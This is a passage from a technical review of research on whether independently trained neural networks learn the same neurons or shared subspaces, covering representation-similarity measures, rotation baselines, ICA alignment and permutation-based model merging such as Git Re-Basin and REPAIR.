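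The failure likely occurred because training was slow and stopped too early, after 4,500 steps. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) attribute it to poor local minima, meaning weights that no small change improves although much better ones exist elsewhere. But a linear prediction with squared error has no such minima, with or without the LASSO penalty. Csiszárik and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating the best unpenalized weights directly with a formula.

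Other evidence suggests that AlexNet's higher layers have more in common across networks than the failed mappings imply. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) used a trained linear layer to join the early layers of one network to the later layers of AlexNet, which had been trained on the same photographs. AlexNet alone had an error rate of 43%. The combined network's error rate was 46% when joined at conv3 or conv4 and 50% when joined at conv5. Lenc and Vedaldi placed their linear layers before the ReLU because they found the layers harder to train after it. Li and colleagues placed theirs after the ReLU, which may have made their mappings harder to fit.

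These combined networks show that a linear map can carry over much of the information needed for classification, but not that individual neurons correspond. The 92% figure for conv4 could therefore still describe its neurons fairly.

### Looking for small shared subspaces

The mapping weights suggested that small groups of neurons in Net1 and Net2 might span the same subspace. To find such groups in conv1, Li and colleagues arranged the weights in a table with a row and a column for each of the 192 neurons in the two networks. They merged the two neurons with the largest weight between them into a cluster, then kept merging the neurons or clusters with the largest average weight between them until one cluster remained.

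Most of the first clusters contained one neuron from each network. This isn't evidence of matching, because the weights in the table between different neurons of the same network were all zero, so two single neurons could join through a nonzero weight only if they came from different networks.

The larger clusters are more informative. Li and colleagues show two in which four neurons from each network respond to similar patterns, and they interpret each cluster as a shared four-dimensional subspace. On a small scale, this would fit the second of the three outcomes described earlier, in which the networks learn the same subspace but use different axes. However, Li and colleagues identified the clusters from prediction weights and pictures, and didn't measure how closely the two networks' subspaces coincide.

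The researchers also tried spectral clustering, which groups neurons by their correlations, including those between neurons in the same network. In conv1, it found groups of neurons that respond to edges at particular angles. One group in conv2 contained three neurons from each network that respond to red and magenta objects. Some clusters in the five convolutional layers contained neurons from only one network, which fits the idea that each network also learns some features of its own.

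*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) calls the 2015 paper's methods for finding groups of neurons "somewhat heuristic". Hopcroft is an author of both papers. Wang and colleagues replaced these methods with an exact definition of when two groups span the same subspace, and found much less similarity than they expected.

### Local and distributed codes

Li and colleagues used their results to address an old debate about whether networks use local or distributed codes. In a local code, a single neuron represents a feature. The traditional example, which they used in a 2016 talk, is a "grandmother neuron" that responds only to one's grandmother. In a distributed code, a pattern across many neurons represents a feature, and no single neuron means much by itself.

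They first consider what independent training runs would produce under each kind of code. In a fully distributed code, neurons serve only as axes for a large subspace, and many other sets of axes would work equally well. Nothing would make two runs arrive at the same axes, so predicting a neuron in one network would take a weighted sum of many neurons in the other. If a neuron instead matches a single neuron in the other network, something must make its direction special, which suggests a local code. If it takes a few neurons together to predict it, Li and colleagues call the code slightly distributed.

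The researchers found neurons of both kinds in conv1 and conv2, and concluded that these layers mix local and slightly distributed codes. They drew no such conclusion for conv3 to conv5, where the mappings failed.

The evidence that the code is only slightly distributed is better for conv1 than for conv2. A sparse mapping supports this claim only if it predicts nearly as well as the best dense mapping. In conv2, the sparse mapping came close to the mapping trained without a penalty, but that mapping was poorly trained. A properly trained dense mapping might predict much better, in which case the relationship between the networks would be less sparse than it appears.

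Csiszárik and colleagues found a sign of this in other convolutional networks. They used linear maps to feed one network's activations into another, and forced more and more of the maps' weights to zero. When they fitted the maps to the activations, as Li and colleagues had, the second network's accuracy fell sharply once about 80% to 90% of the weights were zero. Maps trained directly for classification tolerated sparsity better. By comparison, using 4.7 of 96 predictors in conv1 means about 95% of the weights are negligible, and using 2.5 of 256 in conv2 means about 99% are. The two experiments measure success differently, but Csiszárik and colleagues conclude that the relationship between two layers is usually more complex than a pairing of neurons.

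Even if a neuron recurs across networks, it may not be part of a local code, in which each neuron represents a single feature. A neuron that responds to both wheels and faces could have a very close match in every network if training reliably produced that combination. Li and colleagues mention such neurons but leave open whether networks learn them consistently.

### Missing baselines

Li and colleagues studied one architecture trained on one dataset. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) criticize the whole field for similar narrowness. They say studies typically examine a handful of models on one dataset with one measure of alignment. The lack of a baseline is at least as serious a problem for the match rates in the 2015 experiment.

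Without a rotation baseline, we can't tell how many neurons would have had a partner with a correlation above 0.5 if Net2's axes had been arbitrary. A rough calculation shows that the number could be substantial. If Net1's 96 conv1 neurons were uncorrelated with each other and we compared them with 96 random mixtures of themselves, the best mixture for a given neuron would typically have a correlation of about 0.25 with it. Real neurons in a layer do correlate, so their activations vary along fewer independent directions, which raises the baseline. With about two dozen equally important directions, the best mixture would typically reach about 0.5.

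The baseline may also differ between layers. For 384 uncorrelated neurons, the number in conv4, the same calculation gives about 0.15. A lower baseline could therefore explain some of the fall in average correlation from 0.70 in conv1 to 0.37 in conv4, or about 0.1 of it if the neurons in both layers were uncorrelated.

Brown and colleagues matched neurons one-to-one between pairs of trained networks, did the same for pairs of untrained networks, and averaged the results over all layers. The networks were versions of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, at several widths. At every width except the narrowest, the untrained pairs matched better than the trained pairs. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence against convergent learning at the level of individual neurons.

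If AlexNet behaves in the same way, some of the correlation between Net1 and Net2 comes from the architecture and the photographs, and would be there without any training. But the trained neurons in conv1 include detectors for edges at particular angles and for blobs of color, while an untrained network's filters are random noise. Training must therefore have produced the edge detectors that appear in both networks, even if an untrained pair would have had a similar average correlation.

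## Shared subspaces without shared neurons

Two networks may represent much the same things along different axes. To test this, researchers align two layers using transformations more general than reordering neurons, and measure how much the agreement improves.

### A ladder of permitted maps

Let X and Y hold the activations of the same layer in networks A and B, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Kapoor and colleagues look for the matrix M that minimizes ‖Y − XM‖², then report the correlation between Y and XM. They do this three times, each time choosing M from a larger set.

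| Permitted M | What M can do | Adjustable weights for 512 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorder the neurons | None |
| Orthogonal | Also rotate and reflect the axes | 130,816 |
| Linear | Also stretch and shear | 262,144 |

Every permutation is an orthogonal map, and every orthogonal map is linear, so the smallest error never rises from one row to the next. If a rotation fits much better than a permutation, the two layers place the inputs at similar distances from one another but probably use different axes. If a linear map fits much better than a rotation, the layers share information but differ in how much variance they give each direction. If even the linear map fits badly, some of what B represents cannot be recovered linearly from A.

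A rotation can also match two networks better than a permutation because it averages out noise. Suppose three neurons in A respond to the same feature as one neuron in B, but each of the three adds independent noise with as much variance as the feature itself. The best single neuron in A has a correlation of 0.71 with B's neuron, while the sum of all three reaches 0.87. The rotation does better even though all four neurons respond to the same feature.

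Flexible maps can also fit by chance. With 512 neurons and only 500 images, a linear map can usually reproduce B's activations perfectly, whatever A has learned. More generally, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps can't distinguish between layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs, provided their activations are linearly independent. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the usual estimate of CKA, which ignores rotations, also tends to be too high on small samples. Kapoor and colleagues guard against chance fits by fitting M on four fifths of the inputs and scoring it on the rest.

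### Matching sets of neurons

Wang and colleagues ask which groups of neurons, if any, span the same subspace in two networks, A and B. They treat each neuron as a vector of its activations and compare a set of neurons from A with a set from B. The two sets form a match with tolerance ε if a weighted sum of the other set's neurons can approximate each neuron in either set with an error of at most ε times that neuron's length. With ε = 0, the two sets span exactly the same subspace.

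Combining two matches always gives another match, so there is a single largest one, which Wang and colleagues call the maximum match. Their algorithm for finding it starts with all the neurons of both layers. It deletes every neuron of A that B's remaining neurons can't reproduce within the tolerance, then does the same for B, and repeats until neither layer has any more neurons to delete. The similarity score is the fraction of neurons that remain.

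A simple match is one that we can't build by combining smaller matches. If A and B both have one neuron for horizontal edges and one for vertical edges, there are two simple matches, each with one neuron per network. If B instead has two neurons that each mix the two kinds of edge, all four neurons form one simple match. From the size of the simple matches, we can therefore tell whether individual neurons recur or only large groups do.

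Wang and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet convolutional classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each experiment they trained five networks from different seeds and compared every pair. In most convolutional layers the maximum match was very small, and in the deeper networks it was almost empty. Its size varied little between pairs of seeds.

Layers near the input and output sometimes scored higher, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the networks sharing the same images and the same correct answers, respectively. Even in those layers they found very few small simple matches, and concluded that almost no single neuron or small set of neurons learns a similar representation in both networks. Two untrained networks did show some similarity, which recalls Brown and colleagues' finding that untrained pairs matched better than trained ones.

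### Why other measures give higher scores

Wang and colleagues' criterion is demanding. Ignoring the neurons' means, a tolerance of ε requires the other network to explain at least 1 − ε² of a neuron's variance, which is 75% for ε = 0.5. The lenient threshold in the 2015 experiment, a correlation of 0.5 with one partner, corresponds to ε = 0.87. The criterion is also all-or-nothing, so if each network can explain 70% of the variance of every neuron in the other, linear regression gives a score of 0.7 but the maximum match at ε = 0.5 is empty. Deleting one neuron can also lead to further deletions, because fewer neurons are left to reconstruct those in the other network.

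Variance matters too. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons whose activations vary along 100 uncorrelated directions. One direction has a variance of 100 and is the same in both networks. The other 99 have a variance of 1 each and are unrelated between the networks. Each neuron is an equal mixture of all 100 directions, up to sign. The same pair of layers then gets these scores:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
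| Linear CKA | 0.99 |
| Share of variance explained by linear regression | 0.50 |
| Average canonical correlation (CCA) | 0.01 |
| Maximum match, for any ε below 0.7 | 0 |

CKA is high because it mostly weights directions with large variance. Plain CCA is low because it weights all directions equally. The maximum match is empty because about half of each neuron's variance can't be predicted from the other network.

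Real networks seem to resemble this example somewhat. Kornblith and colleagues compared classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and found that the shared subspace consisted mainly of the directions with the largest variance. The last layer before the output has 64 units, but its shared subspace had about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. CKA correctly matched a layer to its counterpart in another network 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for average CCA and 45.4% for linear regression.

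CCA has not always shown high similarity either. Morcos and colleagues argue that a plain average of the CCA correlations understates what networks share, since many of the directions it counts are noise, so they give more weight to directions that account for more of the neurons' activations. Even with this weighting, they found that the later layers of networks trained from different seeds were quite diverse.

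So the networks could share a good deal of structure even though their maximum matches are nearly empty. Wang and colleagues ask whether their networks learned different representations or whether subspace matching is the wrong way to compare them. Their results are stronger evidence against exact copies of neurons and small groups of neurons than against approximate copies.

### Permutation, rotation and linear maps compared

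Kapoor and colleagues applied all three kinds of map to two ResNets and two VGG networks, each trained from two seeds on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100. To keep the computation manageable, they took one activation per channel for each image, from the center of the grid. A random position gave much the same results.

Agreement was highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth under all three kinds of map. Linear maps did only slightly better than rotations, while permutations did worse than both. Because rotations preserve distances, the small gap between rotations and linear maps means that the networks encode similar distances between images as well as similar information.

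The permutation scores still needed a baseline, which the 2015 experiment lacked. Kapoor and colleagues rotated one network's layer at random and matched the neurons again. For the ImageNet networks, the lowest and highest scores among the layers were:

| Network | Original axes | Rotated axes | Gain from original axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 | 10% to 202% |
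| ResNet50 | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 | 3% to 181% |
| VGG16 | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 | 22% to 81% |
| VGG19 | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 | 42% to 90% |

The percentages make sense as gains relative to the rotated score. Kapoor and colleagues describe them as drops caused by rotation, but a score can't drop by 202%. The largest gain, 202%, means that the original axes scored about three times as high as the rotated ones. On CIFAR-100 the gains were smaller, from −3% to 64%.

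Every layer of the ImageNet networks matched better along its own axes, so the axes agree across seeds more than arbitrary axes would. Kapoor and colleagues also claim a strong one-to-one correspondence between neurons, which is harder to accept because the worst-matched layers score between 0.2 and 0.3, and rotated layers can score above 0.7 with no special axes. In some layers, most of the apparent match between neurons would remain even if the axes were arbitrary.

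The result also held for networks trained without labels. Kapoor and colleagues trained two ResNet50 networks by momentum contrast, which teaches a network to recognize altered versions of the same image, and rotation lowered the networks' average permutation score by 14.87%. Rotation made no detectable difference in vision transformers, but there they compared the vector for a special token that gathers information from the whole image. This vector is part of the residual stream, so the result doesn't show whether the transformers' MLP neurons match.

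Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because ReLU outputs can't be negative. A rotation that keeps every possible list of non-negative activations non-negative can only reorder them. This is a plausible reason for axes to recur, though it assumes that the activations fill the whole non-negative region. If they all lie well inside it, a small rotation also keeps them non-negative. The suggestion that GELU gives transformers more freedom to rotate is weaker, since GELU permits only rotations that reorder the neurons. The lack of any elementwise nonlinearity in the residual stream is a simpler explanation.

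### When the agreement appears and where it breaks down

Most of the agreement under rotation appeared within the first epoch, or pass through the training data, long before accuracy peaked. In some early layers, agreement barely changed or fell slightly, because an untrained early layer is already close to a linear map of the image. In Pythia language models with 160 million parameters, agreement between seeds peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens and then leveled off or declined slightly, although the models kept improving up to 300 billion tokens.

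Kapoor and colleagues infer that the agreement comes more from shared data and architecture than from the final solution to the task. The networks trained without labels support this, since they converged just as early. But one epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million photographs, enough for a network to learn a lot about the task, and the researchers didn't measure when in that epoch the agreement arose.

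They also showed the ImageNet networks 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. Early layers agreed about as well as they did on ordinary photographs. Later layers agreed less, with the lowest agreement on the image sets that the networks classified least accurately. A match measured on ordinary photographs may therefore overstate how similarly two late layers behave in general.

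Both experiments used rotations to align the layers. They show when and where the geometry of two networks agrees, but even when the geometry agrees early, individual neurons may not match as early.

### Alignment up to a rotation

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, give a theoretical reason to expect agreement up to a rotation. If two perfectly trained networks produce the same outputs and their later layers roughly preserve distances, then the distances between inputs in an earlier layer must also be roughly the same in both networks. Two sets of points with the same distances differ only by a rigid map (a rotation, perhaps with a reflection and a shift), but the argument doesn't determine the axes, which correspond to individual neurons.

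Nelson and colleagues use independent component analysis (ICA) to recover axes. ICA rescales a layer's activations so they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then rotates them until the coordinates are as statistically independent as possible. They run ICA on each network separately, then pair up the resulting coordinates. If both networks contain the same independent components, ICA should find them in both, up to order and sign.

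They tested this on pairs of existing models. The table gives the average distance between aligned representations, divided by the largest distance between any two inputs in the representation, so lower is better. The percentage is the share of the improvement from permutation to rigid map that ICA achieved.

| Pair | Permutation | Rigid | Linear | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two seeds | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 (25%) |
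| Masked autoencoders, pair 1 | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 (59%) |
| Masked autoencoders, pair 2 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 (38%) |
| ResNet-18, two runs | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 (40%) |

A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. The models in one of the two pairs here also differ in size, so that comparison tests more than a change of seed.

Only the ResNet-18 row concerns neurons in the strict sense. Its representation comes from the last layer before the classifier, where each coordinate is a ReLU channel averaged over the image. The Pythia representation is a residual stream state near the end of the model, and the masked autoencoders' representations are transformer outputs averaged over image patches. The coordinates in these three rows aren't neurons, and no elementwise nonlinearity singles out their axes, so poor matching by permutation is unsurprising.

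For ResNet-18, a rigid map cuts the error by 46%, and a linear map cuts the remainder by only 15%. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding that rotations do nearly as well as linear maps. For the masked autoencoders, however, a linear map removes more than half of the error that a rigid map leaves. Some of that gain could be overfitting, because Nelson and colleagues fitted and scored the maps on the same data. They also report no rotation baseline, so we can't tell from the table whether ResNet-18's neurons match better than arbitrary axes would.

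### Single neurons and groups

Two layers can have the same average permutation score but different numbers of closely matching neurons. If half of a layer's neurons match perfectly and the other half have correlations of 0.3 with their partners, the average is 0.65, the same as if every neuron had a correlation of 0.65 with its partner. The first layer of the 2015 networks was closer to the uneven case. A layer could therefore fit much better under rotation than under permutation and still contain some neurons that recur almost exactly.

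The size of the recurring groups is also uncertain. Li and colleagues found sparse mappings in the first two layers, which suggested small groups, but Wang and colleagues found hardly any small groups that met their stricter criterion. A good fit under rotation doesn't show how large the groups are, because it could come from many small groups that each rotate separately or from one rotation that mixes the whole layer.

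The ICA results suggest that networks may also share particular axes that aren't their neurons. In ResNet-18, the axes that ICA found separately in each network matched better than the neurons did. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to look for such directions, which can outnumber the neurons.

Agreement under a linear map doesn't by itself imply that individual neurons agree. Yamins and Nayebi prove that it does for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks, but ordinary networks often have more neurons than a minimal solution needs.

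## Merging networks by reordering their neurons

If two networks had the same neurons in different orders, we could reorder one to match the other, average their weights, and get a third network that works as well as the first two. Reordering does make averaging work much better, and the average of two wide networks can be nearly as accurate as the originals. In later experiments, however, very wide networks averaged well even without reordering, so a good average may not mean that the neurons match.

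### Why plain averaging fails

Two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of a number, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose neurons 1 and 2 of network A have incoming weights of 1 and −1. Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order, with incoming weights of −1 and 1. All outgoing weights are 1. Averaging the two networks' weights gives both neurons an incoming weight of 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every x. If we swap B's neurons before averaging, the merged network computes |x|.

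Large networks have the same problem. In *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024) trained VGG-16 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. The error rate rose by about 70 percentage points along the straight line between two of these networks' weights.

Researchers who evolve networks with genetic algorithms met this problem early, because they wanted to combine two parent networks into a working offspring, and named it the competing conventions problem. Uriot and Izzo trained small networks on MNIST handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, then reordered the parents' neurons by correlation before averaging the weights. The offspring kept much of what the parents had learned and even reached a lower validation loss.

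### Loss barriers and the permutation conjecture

Let θ_A and θ_B be lists of all the weights and biases in two networks, and let L be the loss. The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss on the straight line between them:

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ in [0, 1] of { L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)] }

The term in square brackets is the loss the merged network would have if the loss changed evenly from one network to the other. The barrier is usually highest at the midpoint, λ = 1/2, where the merged network is the plain average of the two. In the example above, if x is 1 or −1 equally often and the loss is squared error, the barrier is 1 before the swap and 0 after it. Many papers measure the barrier in error rate instead of loss. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is close to zero.

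In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that if a network is wide enough, most of the solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, can have their neurons reordered so that no barrier remains between them. Ainsworth and colleagues note that this is almost impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width. There are far too many orders to try them all, and a failed search doesn't show that no suitable order exists.

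The restriction to SGD is necessary. Ainsworth and colleagues built two tiny networks by hand that both compute whether a point has a negative first coordinate and a positive second one. One network checks the second coordinate in its first layer and the first coordinate in its second layer, while the other does the reverse. Reordering neurons within layers cannot remove the barrier, because the corresponding neurons are in different layers.

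### Activation matching and weight matching

Ainsworth and colleagues' *Git Re-Basin* (2022) compares several ways to find a good order. Activation matching is close to the one-to-one matching described earlier. Let Z_A and Z_B hold the activations of one layer in each network, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. The method looks for the permutation matrix P that minimizes

‖Z_A − PZ_B‖² = ‖Z_A‖² + ‖Z_B‖² − 2 Σ_ij P_ij (Z_A Z_Bᵀ)_ij

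Reordering doesn't affect the first two terms, so the best P maximizes the final sum. This is an assignment problem with dot products in place of correlations, and Ainsworth and colleagues found that correlations worked equally well. After solving it separately for each layer ℓ, they replace B's weights W_ℓ with P_ℓ W_ℓ P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ and its biases b_ℓ with P_ℓ b_ℓ. P_ℓ reorders the layer's neurons, and P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ reorders their incoming weights to match the previous layer's new order.

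Weight matching uses no data. It looks for the reordering of B that brings its weights as close as possible to A's. Because the order of each layer affects the next, finding the best order for all layers together is NP-hard, so Ainsworth and colleagues settle for a good one:

1. Start with B's original order.
2. Choose a layer and hold the order of every other layer fixed.
3. Score each pair of neurons by the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights.
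4. Solve the assignment problem for these scores and reorder the layer.
5. Move to another layer, and continue until nothing changes.

In matrix form, the scores in step 3 are

S_ℓ = W_ℓ^A P_{ℓ−1} (W_ℓ^B)ᵀ + (W_{ℓ+1}^A)ᵀ P_{ℓ+1} W_{ℓ+1}^B

The whole procedure took 33 seconds for ResNet50. Going back over the layers until nothing changed raised the merged network's accuracy on ImageNet from about 7% after a single pass to 51%.

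On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed the loss barrier between two ResNet20 networks with 32 times the usual number of channels. It was the first method to do this for independently trained ResNets. At the usual width, a barrier remained. On ImageNet, reordering cut the barrier between two ResNet50 networks by 67%.

### Rescaling the merged network

Even good matches leave merged neurons with too little variation, as Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) showed in *REPAIR*. They found that matched neurons typically have a correlation of only about 0.4. If two neurons have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, their average has a variance of

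(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²)/4 = σ²(1 + ρ)/2

With ρ = 0.4, the variance is 0.7σ², a loss of 30%. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, before the nonlinearity, but the loss tends to compound with depth. In merged VGG and ResNet50 networks, the variance fell more than tenfold by the last layers. Jordan and colleagues call this variance collapse. It leaves a network hardly able to distinguish images, because its late neurons respond to all of them in nearly the same way.

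Their method, REPAIR, rescales and shifts each neuron of the merged network until its mean and standard deviation equal the weighted averages of those in the two original networks. About 5,000 training images are enough to measure these values. The accuracies at the midpoint, after reordering in every case, were:

| Networks | Dataset | Before REPAIR | After REPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
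| ResNet20, 8× width, BatchNorm | CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| ResNet20, 8× width, LayerNorm | CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | below 1% | 41.1% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet50, 2× width | ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet18 networks had an accuracy of 95.5% on CIFAR-10, so merging reduced accuracy very little. On ImageNet, the barrier after REPAIR was still 20.1 percentage points for ResNet50 and 12.9 for the double-width version.

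Ainsworth and colleagues reached a zero barrier on CIFAR-10 without REPAIR because their networks used layer normalization (LayerNorm), as the two ResNet20 rows show. LayerNorm rescales activations afresh for every input, which partly undoes the collapse. Standard ResNets use batch normalization (BatchNorm), which relies on averages saved during training, and these no longer fit the merged network.

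Rescaling doesn't remove the need to reorder neurons. When Jordan and colleagues applied REPAIR to networks without first aligning their neurons, accuracy near the midpoint remained poor. They also concede that REPAIR departs from the conjecture, which concerns the plain straight line between two sets of weights.

### Whether a successful merge means that neurons match

Merging would work if every neuron had an exact partner with the same weights, but successful merging doesn't show that such partners exist. Networks merged almost without loss on CIFAR-10 even though their matched neurons typically had a correlation of about 0.4, at which a neuron accounts for only 16% of its partner's variance.

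Brown and colleagues tested the inference by repeating Jordan and colleagues' experiment with ResNet20 at widths up to 32 times the original. They measured both the barrier and the average correlation of matched neurons. The barrier fell as the networks got wider, but the correlation hardly changed. If better merging came from better-matched neurons, the correlation should have risen.

They then averaged networks without reordering their neurons, and the barrier also fell as the networks got wider. Jordan and colleagues had missed this because they did not recompute the BatchNorm averages when they tested unaligned networks.

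Brown and colleagues suggest that wide networks tolerate noise better. On this account, adding B's weights to A's is like adding noise to A, which keeps working if it is robust enough. To check this, they averaged a trained network with a random one whose weights were equally large. The loss of accuracy still shrank with width, even though the random network had learned no features.

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, merged very wide networks with little loss of accuracy and no reordering. For ResNet-20 at 32 times the usual width, plain averaging lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 5.1 when weight matching was used first. For VGG-11 at 16 times the usual width, the drops were 1.3 and 7.0 points. Each figure is an average of three merges whose results varied a lot, so this is weak evidence that reordering does harm, but reordering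 clearly wasn't needed. Randomly reordering the neurons before merging also left accuracy high.

The absolute-value example shows how this can work. Suppose each network has four neurons, but A uses only the first two and B only the last two, with all other weights at zero. Averaging the networks halves the incoming and outgoing weights of all four neurons. The averaged network therefore contains both originals, each at a quarter of its strength, and outputs their sum, |x|/2, which has the right shape at half the size. This would work just as well if B computed |x| in an entirely different way, because its neurons never mix with A's.

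Ito and colleagues found something similar in real networks. As width grew, a smaller share of neurons had large inputs, and these neurons overlapped less between the two networks. Each network's weights also responded increasingly weakly to the other's activations. The merged network therefore behaved like an ensemble, which runs both networks and averages their outputs. Its outputs were too small, as in the example, which raises the loss without changing the predicted class. The loss barrier came close to zero only after Ito and colleagues rescaled the outputs.

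The effect depended on strong weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. With a coefficient of 0.0001 instead of 0.003, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 had large barriers again. Jordan and colleagues trained their ResNet20 networks with the weaker setting, and Brown and colleagues copied their setup, so a lack of overlap probably doesn't fully explain why Brown and colleagues' unaligned barrier fell.

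Even when reordering helps, it may not do so by pairing near-identical neurons. In an earlier paper, *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024), Ito, Yamada and Kumagai found that weight matching does not bring two networks' weights as close together as researchers had thought. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength, called its singular value. Weight matching aligns the directions with large singular values, which contribute most to the layer's output. Each such direction usually involves many neurons, so two layers could share the strongest directions even if most of their individual neurons match poorly.

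### Whether untrained networks are a fair baseline

Brown and colleagues found that untrained networks match better than trained ones at all but the narrowest width. This may be weaker evidence against convergent learning than it seems, because two untrained networks can match well for reasons that have nothing to do with learning.

The neurons in two random networks all come from the same distribution. With enough neurons, almost any neuron in one network will have a close match in the other, at least in early layers with few inputs. Sharma and colleagues cite a related theorem by Entezari and colleagues that two random, sufficiently wide two-layer networks very probably have linear mode connectivity after reordering.

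Matches are even easier to find when the inputs are photographs, because neighboring pixels tend to have similar values and the outputs of many random filters therefore mostly follow the image's brightness. If a layer's activations vary along only a few directions, even arbitrary axes will match fairly well, as the rough calculation for the 2015 networks showed. Training may spread activations over more directions, which would reduce how well we should expect neurons to match by chance.

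Suppose, for example, that untrained neurons have an average correlation of 0.5 with their partners, both before and after a random rotation of one network. Trained neurons have an average correlation of 0.4, which falls to 0.2 after a rotation. The untrained networks would match better, but only the trained ones would have axes in common. Brown and colleagues did not report a rotated baseline for either kind of network, though Kapoor and colleagues' trained ImageNet classifiers did match better along their original axes than along rotated ones.

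Brown and colleagues' results still make it unlikely that wide ResNets are reordered copies of one another, but an average over all neurons and layers could hide some neurons that recur across networks.

### One order for many networks

A chance match between two networks would probably not survive changes to both of them. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a good order does. They matched two trained VGG-16 networks and then applied the same order to saved copies from throughout training. The error barrier was only 3 to 8 percentage points at every stage. (The earliest copies tell us little, because two networks that both guess at random can't have much of a barrier between them.)

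The same neuron order also worked for pruned versions of the networks, in which most weights are zero. Sharma and colleagues also transferred the pattern of deleted weights from one network to another. They reordered the second network to match the first, deleted the same weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and trained it again. The second network reached full accuracy with as little as 7% of its weights, but without the reordering it didn't reach full accuracy at any level of pruning.

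This is better evidence of a real correspondence than a single low barrier, since a pattern chosen for one network's neurons was useful for another's. It also suggests that neurons take on their roles early in training. In a related test, two copies of a network shared about the first five epochs of training and then saw the data in different orders. At the end of training, there was no barrier between them, even without reordering their neurons.

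Ainsworth and colleagues had failed to find linear mode connectivity early in training. Sharma and colleagues' result suggests that suitable neuron orders existed but weight matching couldn't find them. In their experiments, weight matching failed on copies trained for fewer than about 80 epochs and on heavily pruned networks. The method relies on large weights, which appear late in training. Deleting the smallest weights didn't affect its performance, but deleting weights at random made it worse. Activation matching was usually more reliable.

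If the same neurons recurred in every training run, two networks matched to a third should also match each other. Sharma and colleagues distinguish weak connectivity, where each pair of networks may need its own reordering, from strong connectivity, where a single reordering of each network removes the barriers between all of them. They tested for strong connectivity by matching networks A and B separately to a third network, C, and then merging A with B. The barrier shrank as the networks got wider but stayed much higher than when they matched A directly to B.

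We would expect this from correlations of 0.4. If a neuron in A and a neuron in B each have a correlation of 0.4 with the same neuron in C, and have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other is only 0.16. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that other matching methods might do better, so the result doesn't rule out strong connectivity.

Another approach is to prevent the order from being arbitrary. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which some weights have fixed values that differ between neurons but stay the same in every run. The neurons are then no longer interchangeable, and training may put the same feature on the same neuron each time. This doesn't always work. For example, a neuron with no access to one pixel may be able to infer that pixel's value from neighboring pixels, so it can still learn any feature. Because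 training tends to favor small weights, the order becomes predictable only if some features need much larger weights in one neuron than in another.

Bürgin and colleagues treat successful merging without reordering as a sign that features have fixed places. Ito and colleagues' very wide networks are a counterexample, since they merged well even with their neurons in random order.

### Merging transformers

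Aligning transformers takes more than reordering their neurons. According to Bürgin and colleagues, Imfeld and colleagues (2024), Verma and Elbayad (2024), and Theus and colleagues (2025) extend alignment to architectures such as transformers and to changes other than permutations. *Deep Model Merging*, a survey by Khan, Nief and colleagues (2024), lists Imfeld and colleagues' method under soft alignment, in which a neuron can correspond to a weighted combination of several others.

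The parts of a transformer such as GPT-2 allow different changes:

| Part | Changes that preserve the function |
|---|---|
| MLP neurons | Reordering |
| Attention heads | Reordering whole heads |
| Queries and keys within a head | Any invertible linear map, with the matching inverse |
| Values within a head | Any invertible linear map, which the output weights undo |
| Residual stream | Rotation, with a restriction from LayerNorm |

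Unlike the MLP, attention has no elementwise nonlinearity on its queries, keys or values. A head computes how much one position attends to another from the dot product qᵀk of a query and a key. If we replace q with Aq and k with (A⁻¹)ᵀk, for any invertible matrix A, the dot product stays the same, because qᵀAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀk = qᵀk.

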